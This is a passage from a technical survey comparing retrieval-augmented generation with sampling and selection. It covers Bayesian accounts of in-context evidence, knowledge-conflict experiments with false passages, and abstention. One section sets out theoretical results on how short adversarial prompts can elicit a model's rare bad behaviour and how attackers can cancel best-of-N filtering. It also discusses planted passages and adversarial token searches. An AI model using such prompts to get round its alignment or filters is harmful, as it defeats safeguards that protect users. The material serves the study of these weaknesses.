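No factor like N appears because the formula doesn't tie $p(y\mid x,d)$ to $p(y\mid x)$. Probability theory does supply one link, for an ideally consistent forecaster. Such a forecaster's probability for an answer, before reading anything, is the average of its probabilities after each passage it might read, weighted by how much it expected each one. Writing $m(d\mid x)$ for that expectation gives

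$$p(y\mid x,d)\le\frac{p(y\mid x)}{m(d\mid x)}.$$

So a passage can raise an answer's probability a great deal only if the passage itself was unlikely, as almost any text is. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of $2^{-100}$, so the limit is a factor of $2^{100}$. Language models are not perfectly consistent forecasters, but the comparison shows why the methods differ: selection works with texts that the model is likely to write within N tries, while retrieval supplies one that it would almost never write.

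Running the model once per passage limits how much a single passage can change the output. If five passages have equal weight and one is false, that passage adds at most 0.2 to the probability of D under RAG-Sequence. If the model gives D a probability of 0.95 when it reads the false passage, the passage adds 0.19. In a joint prompt, the five passages have no fixed weights, and the model may follow the false one completely. Separate runs give little protection if someone writes the false passage to match the question so closely that the retriever gives it most of the weight.

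### Text as evidence

A common explanation of why input text has so much influence treats it as evidence. On this account, training leaves the model with many latent concepts (topics, tasks, kinds of speaker), and the input changes how much weight each one gets. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as

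$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)\,dc,\qquad p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c),$$

where $x$ is now the entire input, including any examples or passages, and $c$ is a concept. For one concept $c$ and its alternative $c'$, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, and the second is the evidence in the text. Evidence adds to the log odds, so as it accumulates, the probability follows a sigmoid curve. The probability barely changes at first, climbs steeply around one half and then levels off.

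The invented question shows how this favours unlikely answers. Raising A from 0.02 to 0.95 multiplies its odds by 931, which takes 6.8 nats of evidence. Raising D to 0.95 multiplies its odds by 19 million, which takes 16.8 nats. D needs only about two and a half times as much evidence as A, although it starts out 20,000 times less likely.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They filled the input with up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath, answering yes-or-no questions about itself, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Each further example added less than the one before, so they modelled the log odds after $n$ examples as

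$$b+g\,n^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa<1,$$

where $b$ is the prior log odds and $g$ sets the strength of the evidence. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona, which shifted the log odds by a constant amount. For strengths of push that they had left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities correlated with the real ones at 0.98.

The formula also predicts that the new behaviour becomes more likely than not at $n^*=(-b/g)^{1/\kappa}$. With invented values of $g=2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, A would pass one half after 4 pieces of evidence and D after 48. Someone who tried ten pieces on D and saw almost no effect could wrongly conclude that no amount of evidence would change the model's behaviour.

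These experiments used persona examples rather than retrieved passages, and each concept had only one alternative. A passage that states the answer is probably much stronger evidence than one more persona example. The model is also only roughly Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* splits the error of such a model into the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have and a "Bayes gap", which is how far the trained model falls short of that ideal.

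The evidence term measures how well the text fits each concept, given what the model learned in training. No term in the equations depends on whether the text is true, so a false passage written like an encyclopaedia entry can carry as much weight as a true one.

### How far input text can move a frozen model

Two groups have tried to prove how much the input can control a model's output. One uses the Bayesian account to ask how much text would bring out a behaviour the model rarely shows. The other uses control theory to ask which outputs some input could produce.

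#### Behaviour expectation bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and ask how far a prompt can lower the average score of what the model writes. They make three assumptions:

- The model's distribution is a mixture, $\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$, of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, with $\alpha$ above zero.
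- The two parts are distinguishable. In text written by $P_-$, each new sentence has a KL divergence of more than $\beta$ nats, on average, between what $P_-$ and $P_+$ would write next.
- The bad part stays bad. After any prompt, its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$.

Under these assumptions, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

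$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right).$$

The proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from $P_-$. Each sentence adds about $\beta$ nats of evidence for the bad part, so after roughly $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences the evidence outweighs the low prior $\alpha$. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises the evidence needed by only 6.9 nats. The proof would work equally well for a rare behaviour that someone wanted.

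Best-of-N gives little protection against an attacker. Wolf and colleagues prove that drawing N answers and returning the best-behaved one adds only a $\log N$ term inside the formula's brackets, even with a perfect scorer. Selection makes good answers at most N times as likely, so an attacker can cancel it by making them N times rarer, which takes $\log N$ more nats of evidence. If each sentence supplies 10 nats, cancelling best-of-1,000 takes less than one extra sentence.

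A fixed system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps more, because it also counts as evidence, so the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. The model's own polite replies earlier in a conversation have the same effect.

To get realistic values, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models to behave badly and used them as stand-ins for $P_-$. They estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. The first range means that the bad part's weight is between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. For one behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the estimates imply a switch at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour did deteriorate at about that length.

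The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not how an ordinary passage would affect the model. A retrieved document poses this risk only if it contains text of the kind that the bad part would write. The stand-ins are also separate models, since nobody knows how to extract the parts of a real mixture. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was five times higher in the chat model than in the same model before alignment training. This training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

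#### Reachable sets

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat the model as a machine and the prompt as its control signal. An output is reachable from a given text if some added input makes the model produce that output at temperature zero. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if at most a share $\epsilon$ of the target outputs are unreachable with added inputs of $k$ tokens or fewer.

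Their theorem covers a single self-attention layer, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. For each token, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. One part of that average comes from the fixed text and another from the added tokens. If the fixed part points too far away from the desired output, the added part cannot cancel the difference. In symbols, the desired output is out of reach if, for any token $i$ of the fixed text,

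$$\lVert Y^{i}_{\perp}\rVert>k\,\gamma_i,$$

where $Y^{i}_{\perp}$ is the component of the layer's original output at right angles to the desired one. The number $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted size of the added tokens' vectors. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so longer inputs rule out fewer outputs. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't extend to the whole stack.

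For whole models, Bhargava and colleagues ran searches instead, using Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now old. They took short extracts from Wikipedia and looked for up to ten tokens that, placed before an extract, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the word that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens. When targets were picked evenly from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. These figures are lower bounds, since a better search might succeed more often.

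One result fits the Bayesian account badly, because if text worked purely as evidence, less likely outputs should need more of it. Among the tokens that the search could make the most likely output, initially unlikely ones needed no more added text than likely ones, and four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough even for one of the least likely. This is probably because the search could use gibberish, while the Bayesian account describes text resembling the model's training data. Retrieved passages are usually readable, so the account should describe their effect better, except where an attacker has planted the passage. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs, and steering a long answer may be much harder.

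### When retrieval hurts

A failed search usually still returns something, and an irrelevant or mistaken passage can lead the model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right. The earlier calculation left out this harm. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time closed-book, 95% of the time with a good passage and 40% of the time with a bad one. If the search returns a good passage 80% of the time and a bad one otherwise, the model's accuracy falls to 84%. Retrieval would improve accuracy here only if the search succeeded at least 91% of the time. On the invented question, a bad passage can do little harm because A starts at only 0.02.

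#### Benefit and detriment

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the effect of retrieval into a benefit and a detriment. Let $p_R$ be the distribution that a language model would learn from the retrieved passages alone, and let $z^*$ be the latent concept that those passages share. For any other concept $z$, the theory compares

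$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)}_{\text{benefit}}-\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z^*)\big)}_{\text{detriment}}.$$

The benefit is large when the passages contain a lot that the model would not otherwise have predicted. The detriment is large when the model assigns the passages low probability even given their shared concept, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a conflict with the model's own knowledge. As the benefit minus the detriment grows, the competing concept loses weight exponentially and the model's output follows the passages more closely. The derivation assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple process with unseen states, and several of its steps are approximations.

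The theory yields a rule for each token. The system runs the model with the passages and without them (closed-book), and measures the distance between two distributions by summing their absolute differences. If the distribution with retrieval is closer to $p_R$ than to the closed-book distribution, the benefit of retrieval outweighs the detriment, and the system should keep the token that retrieval favours.

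The rule doesn't require judging whether the passages are good, which is both convenient and a weakness. If we treat the answer to the invented question as one token and retrieve the false passage for D, D has probability 0.95. This distribution differs by 0.1 from one that gives D probability 1 and by 1.9 from the base distribution, so the rule keeps D. Xu and colleagues justify the word "benefit" by considering a perfect passage, where moving towards the text means moving towards the truth. For any other passage, the difference measures how closely the model follows the text, so it is a better guide to whether the answer is faithful to the passage than to whether it is accurate.

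#### How many passages are useful

Adding passages raises the chance of including the right one but also brings in worse matches. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, study this in linear regression, where the model must infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They treat retrieved texts as extra examples whose noise depends on the question, and find that such a system's performance has a limit that ordinary in-context learning does not have.

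*Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (Lad and Hao, 2026) gives a limit on how many retrieved passages are useful to a frozen model. If the noise variance of the $i$-th best match grows like $i^q$ and the inputs have $v$ dimensions, the useful number of passages grows only as $v^{1/(2q)}$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 dimensions would allow about 100 passages when $q=1$ and 10 when $q=2$. These numbers shouldn't be applied to real documents, which have no obvious $v$ or $q$, but it is plausible that a system should include fewer passages when the matches get worse more quickly. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* finds that a model needs fewer examples when retrieval aligns them with the question.

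Lad and Hao's results, which concern fine-tuning on retrieved data, suggest that giving every example the same weight causes more of the trouble than the noise does. A simplified linear attention layer weights examples equally, and its error grows without limit as examples accumulate. Ordinary least squares, given the same examples, keeps improving. For example, if three measurements have noise variances of 1, 4 and 9, averaging them equally gives a variance of 1.56, which is worse than using the first alone. Weighting each by its reliability gives 0.73, and further measurements can only lower it.

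Real attention can weight passages unequally, so a good model might avoid the limit if it can tell which passages to trust. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that a model can't do this perfectly. It applies Fano's inequality, which converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, to distinguishing relevant tokens from noise.

#### Deciding question by question

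If retrieval helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could decide for each question whether to use it. *BalanceRAG* (2026) gives a practical reason to try this, reporting that the model scores about the same with and without retrieval on many questions but answers some correctly only with retrieval.

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, work out the best such decision in a simplified setting. They replace the language model with a frozen classifier $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and the search with a memory of labelled examples. For each question, the retriever finds the $k$ nearest examples and uses the share with each label as its own prediction, $\hat r$. A gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

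$$p(y\mid x)=(1-\lambda(x))\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)+\lambda(x)\,\hat r(y\mid x).$$

In the simplest version the gate is either 0 or 1. Let $\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and $\ell_r$ be the cross-entropies of the two predictions, a standard measure of error that punishes giving the truth a low probability. Let $w$ be a trust score, close to 1 when the retrieved examples lie near the question and close to 0 when they lie far away. The best gate uses retrieval exactly when

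$$\ell_r(x)+\zeta\,(1-w(x))<\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}(x),$$

where $\zeta$ sets the penalty for relying on distant examples.

On the invented question, the model's cross-entropy is $-\log 0.02$, or 3.9. If eight of the ten nearest examples have the answer A, the retriever's cross-entropy is 0.22. With $\zeta=2$ the penalty can't exceed 2, so the gate uses retrieval no matter how distant the examples are. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy would be 0.11 and the gate would never use this retriever.

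Biau and Boyer divide questions into three regions. In the gain region, retrieval lowers the cross-entropy and gives its most probable label at least as much probability as the model did. In the no-switch region, the gate keeps the model's own prediction. Between them is a trade-off region, where retrieval lowers the cross-entropy but gives its most probable label less probability than the model did. This happens when the model ranks the right label first but is overconfident. If the true probabilities of two labels are 70% and 30%, a model that assigns them 97% and 3% has a higher cross-entropy than a retriever that assigns them 70% and 30%. Switching to the retriever corrects the probabilities without changing which label is most probable.

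The framework is meant as a tractable stand-in for RAG, with no prompt and no attention over documents. The ideal gate also depends on the true probabilities, which a real system doesn't have, so it must use held-out examples to estimate when retrieval helps. If the memory contains confident falsehoods close to the question, the trust score will be high and the gate may let them through.

### How much information each method adds

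Mutual information, written $I$, measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. It allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Let $T$ be the true answer, $S$ the $N$ samples and $K$ the number of the sample that the scorer picks. The samples and $K$ together determine the returned answer, so

$$I(T;\text{answer})\le I(T;S)+I(T;K\mid S)\le I(T;S)+\log_2N.$$

The first term is the information already in the samples, and the second is what the scorer adds. The second term can't exceed $\log_2N$ bits, however much information the scorer has, because $K$ has only $N$ possible values. Choosing block by block allows another $\log_2N$ bits for each block.

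A date of birth within a known century is one of about 36,500 days, so specifying it takes about 15.2 bits. If the model assigns every day equal probability, a scorer would need at least 36,500 samples to convey the whole date, but a retrieved passage can state it in one line. Majority voting adds no information, because the samples alone determine the winner.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) extends this to any method that only runs a fixed model for longer. It considers arbitrary facts, where the true answer to each question is equally likely to be any of $M$ candidates and the answers to other questions give no clue. A method may query the model any number of times, choose each query based on earlier replies, and combine the replies in any way. This covers long chains of reasoning as well as voting.

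Everything such a method learns about the truth must pass through the model $\hat p$ and then through the transcript of its replies. Information can only be lost at each stage:

$$I(T;\text{answer})\le I(T;\text{transcript})\le I(T;\hat p).$$

If training never included the fact, the last term is zero, and no amount of computation will help. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate, with $I$ now in nats:

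$$\Pr[\text{wrong}]\ge1-\frac{I(T;\hat p)+\log2}{\log M}.$$

For a date of birth the model has not learned, this bound gives an error rate of at least 93%. The bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

Few real facts are completely arbitrary. A model may be able to guess a nationality from a name, or a decade of birth from a career. It may also hold a fact that it seldom produces, as with answer A at 2%. Zhao and colleagues call cases like these, where extra computation can help, compute-limited, and the others information-limited. To illustrate the difference, they had GPT-5 mini reason for longer on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, accuracy stayed the same despite nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than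 ten points.

The argument covers only methods with no outside source of information, and many scorers used for selection are such a source. A test suite runs the code, a person may know the answer, and a verifier may look it up. A reward model adds what it learned in training. These scorers can supply facts that the language model never learned, but only up to $\log_2N$ bits and only if a sample contains the right answer.

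A system can therefore put a document in the prompt or show it only to a scorer that chooses among 64 closed-book answers. A false document in the prompt can raise the probability of D to 0.95, but if only the scorer sees it, that probability can't exceed 0.000064. Showing the document only to the scorer also limits the benefit of a true document. If the document contains the correct answer, the scorer can raise the probability of A to 0.73 with 64 samples, compared with 0.95 when the model reads the document itself.

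## Experiments that vary the retrieved text

In theory, one passage can change a frozen model's answer to almost anything. To measure how much passages change answers in practice, researchers keep the model and the question fixed and vary the passage. They first ask the question closed-book (without a passage) and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a passage that supports a different answer, and check which of the two the model gives.

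The usual score is the memorisation ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define as

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it switches to the substitute in the passage. The ratio ignores all other answers, so a ratio of 10% could describe a model that follows the passage 90% of the time, or one that follows it 9% of the time and usually gives neither answer.

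### A false sentence, with and without an earlier answer

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran this experiment on five models, using 9,970 calls. The 450 questions came from PopQA, a set of simple factual questions built from Wikidata, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a program drew a wrong answer of the right type and put it in a confidently worded sentence. For example, the false sentence about one film named David Nutter as the director instead of Gus Trikonis.

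The models answered each question closed-book, then again with the false sentence before the question. In a third test, the prompt also quoted the model's closed-book answer back to it ("You said..."). In a fourth, that answer appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user replied with the false sentence, saying that it came from a new source that disagreed. A final experiment used 100 of the questions and told the models which source to trust. The table gives closed-book accuracy, followed by the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

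| Model | Correct closed-book | False sentence alone | Earlier answer quoted | Earlier answer as its own turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

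When the false sentence was the only evidence in the prompt, the models nearly always repeated it. Four of the five were noticeably more resistant when a previous turn contained their own answer. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model's earlier replies count as evidence. But only this version of the prompt said that a new source disagreed, so some of the resistance may come from that warning.

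The closed-book column shows that the models were already wrong on roughly half the questions. On those, following the false sentence only replaced one wrong answer with another, so the 99.1% rate does not measure how many correct beliefs the sentence overturned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* by keeping only exam questions that each of their five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote an encyclopaedia-style article supporting a wrong option, and the five models still chose that option in most cases.

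#### Popular facts and implausible substitutes

Jeripity Venkata split the questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. When the conversation included the model's earlier answer, Claude adopted the false answer on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. The rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rate barely changed. In a regression, the odds of following the sentence fell by 58% to 69%, depending on the model, for every tenfold increase in page views (31% to 40% per unit of log page views). A model's training data presumably contains more about popular subjects, so its prior log odds for the right answer should be higher, and the same sentence should change its answer less often.

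However, some of the false answers were absurd, as Jeripity Venkata found by reading the 60 cases in which Llama resisted the false sentence even when it appeared alone. Llama had answered most of these questions correctly closed-book, but a minority had absurd false sentences. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, first broadcast in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. A model that rejects such a sentence may be reacting to its absurdity more than relying on a firm memory of the right answer. The absurdity is probably also easier to spot when the subject is famous, which would exaggerate the popularity effect. With all 60 questions removed, Llama's popularity effect shrank by about half but remained statistically significant.

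### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found models that kept to their memorised answers, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had found models that readily changed theirs. Jeripity Venkata attributes this apparent contradiction to differences in the quality of the passages.

Longpre and colleagues replaced the name that answered a question with another name and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so that a text about the First World War said the United States declared war on Taiwan. They tested T5 models they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. A model trained on Natural Questions gave the substitute answer to at most a little over half the questions, and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

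Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same eight models, so their evidence is more direct. When the passage had swapped names, the models often kept their own answers. In one example, the passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. They then had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support the false answer. Given two such passages and no opposing ones, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of only 3.7%, and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. The three-regime study didn't vary the quality of its false sentences, so its explanation of the disagreement rests on Xie and colleagues' comparison.

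Passage quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues' models had also been trained on some of the test questions. In one experiment, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared there. The ratio also rose when they trained the model with worse search results, presumably because this taught it to ignore passages. Qwen3-8B, a newer open model that has not had this training, usually follows even crude swaps. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) compares the likelihood that Qwen3-8B gives to the passage's answer and to its own. The passage's answer was more likely in 88% of cases with name swaps and 98% with fluent counter-evidence, so fluency still helps, but only by ten points.

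The number of passages also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for Fusion-in-Decoder, a model trained to read many passages at once. When the passages disagree, models tend to give the answer that most of them support, with a bias towards their own answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one opposing it, its memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0%. With two passages on each side, the ratio rose to 63.3%, though the balance of evidence was the same.

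The order of the passages can matter just as much. Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. ChatGPT showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The idea that models weigh evidence doesn't obviously explain this, since swapping two passages adds no evidence.

### The effect of the task

Jeripity Venkata's final experiment compared two prompts. One told the models to answer only from the document, and all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Gemini 11.8%, and DeepSeek 70.8%. No other change in the study had such a large effect. Gemini's result also shows that its deference to the document in the other tests was a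 default that the prompt could change.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give a reason to doubt that an instruction is enough to protect the stronger models. They established each model's own answers by asking in several ways, then used the same conflicts between passage and answer in different tasks. One task was to copy a sentence from the passage, another was to answer from the passage alone, and a third was to answer from the model's own knowledge alone. Each passage either agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. An absurd passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

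Conflict made little difference on the copying task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. The score counts how often the model's answer matched that knowledge. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because the plausible contradictions were real texts from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer.

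The same kind of instruction held GPT-5.5 to 6.1% in one study but did not work for GPT-5.2 on most questions in the other. The difference in passages probably matters more than the difference in models. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, a few of them ridiculous, and warned of errors, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages of realistic text. If the passages explain the gap, the instruction works worst against those most likely to mislead a human reader too.

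Models also have trouble following the opposite instruction. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted the model's own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Models relied on the passage more when it was repeated to match the length of a version with added explanations, and repetition worked about as well as the explanations or better. In the own-knowledge task, repetition distracted the models less than the explanations did.

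### Whether models notice a wrong passage

A user can recover from a false passage if the system points out that the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Luo and colleagues looked for such warnings in the short justifications their models wrote with each answer. Every prompt contained a conflict, and about a third of the justifications mentioned it. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their own answer. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification, which is the only part many users see.

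In a second experiment, the models had to use false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, where failing to flag them would do the most harm.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested whether a prompt could make a model check the retrieved text. For a worst case, they took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% correctly. They didn't run the same questions without the passage, so it is unclear how much of the failure the passage caused. When they had the model write out the passage's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim on which they differed and judge that claim, accuracy rose to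 62.0%.

They also built a larger set of 2,250 questions, each with a clean passage and a corrupted one. The corrupted passages did less harm than expected. The model scored 63.0% with them and 44.7% closed-book, probably because many still contained useful clues. Just telling the model to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts raised the score to 73.5%, and the full procedure raised it to 78.1%. But on the clean passages, the full procedure lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than 54% of retrieved passages were corrupt. That might happen in a system under attack (a later section covers deliberate tampering), but it is very unlikely with an ordinary search engine.

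### Incomplete and irrelevant passages

Most bad retrieval returns text that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question, rather than text that is false, and the best response is usually to say that the answer isn't there. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is relevant but insufficient.

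Joren and colleagues sorted each response as correct, wrong or withheld. Adding retrieved text raised overall accuracy, but it also made the models withhold answers less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withheld an answer on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

They also had people label 115 difficult questions and their passages as sufficient or insufficient. The table gives the results as percentages.

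| Model | Sufficient: correct | Withheld | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

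With insufficient passages, the models declined to answer at least half the questions, but when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were wrong more often than right. These models are now old, and each half of the table covers only 50 or 60 questions, which differ between the halves. Good passages about obscure questions are hard to find, and models are less likely to know the answers, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. The same caution applies to the rise in Gemma's wrong answers that Rashtchian and Juan highlight, from 10.2% with no passage to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

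An insufficient passage can still be useful. On three standard benchmarks, the larger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the retrieved passage was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models mostly relied on what they had learned in training, but that in some cases the passage supplied a missing link or clarified the question. Refusing to answer whenever the passage is insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by basing refusals on both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points on the questions the model answered.

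Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, kept the questions the same and varied only the passages. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters read five passages per question. In one condition, no passage contained the answer, and in another, one passage contained it with a false name, date or number swapped in. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained a false answer, and 63% of those replies repeated the false answer. Joren and colleagues' definition counts a passage with a false answer as sufficient, so the models were arguably following the prompt. Checking each reply against the model's closed-book answer cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct replies.

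Small models can therefore abstain reliably if the prompt tells them to, so the tendency to guess that Joren and colleagues found looks less like a fixed effect of retrieval. That tendency varies greatly between models. Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage with questions for which each model had a firm closed-book answer. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its original answer only 9.8% of the time, while Llama 2 chose an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. Neither model usually kept its closed-book answer, so the assumption that a failed search leaves the base distribution unchanged is too optimistic, at least for these older models.

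### What a single answer leaves out

Many of these experiments, including the three-regime study and the one by Chen and colleagues, record one answer per prompt at temperature 0. This shows roughly which answer was most probable, but not by how much. A passage that raises the probability of answer D from one in a million to 0.45 would count as having no effect if answer A still had a probability of 0.50.

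A following rate is also a share of questions, so it doesn't show how probable the passage's answer was on each one. Suppose two models each choose between two one-word answers and follow the passage on 85% of questions at temperature 0. The first gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.99 on those questions and 0.01 on the rest, while the second gives it 0.51 and 0.49. With sampling at temperature 1, the first model would follow the passage 84% of the time and the second 51%. This difference affects how easily selection could recover a model's own answer. On a question where the passage's answer was the more probable one, it would take 69 samples from the first model to have at least an even chance of seeing the model's own answer, and two from the second.

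Some studies measure more than which answer a model ranks first. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* uses likelihoods, though its published rates count only which of the two answers is more likely. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) proposes a susceptibility score for how much different passages change a model's answers. Among questions with a memorisation ratio below 0.2, the ratio can't separate facts that the passage overrode from facts that the model never learned, but the susceptibility score still shows differences between them.

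Small gaps between models in a single run may also be noise, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. A larger worry is that most of these experiments use text written or edited to contradict one fact. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from such text may not carry over to what a real search returns.

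## Experiments that sample and select without retrieval

A system that selects among samples can fail because no sample contains the correct answer, or because it picks a wrong answer over the correct one. The user sees a wrong answer either way, but a better scorer can fix only the second failure. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask closed-book questions, draw a very large number of samples, and then add the correct answer to the samples by hand if it is missing.

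### A thousand samples per question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,700 questions and three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author, and had a single right answer that was hard to guess. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and then 1,000 more times at temperature 1. Another language model graded the answers against a reference.

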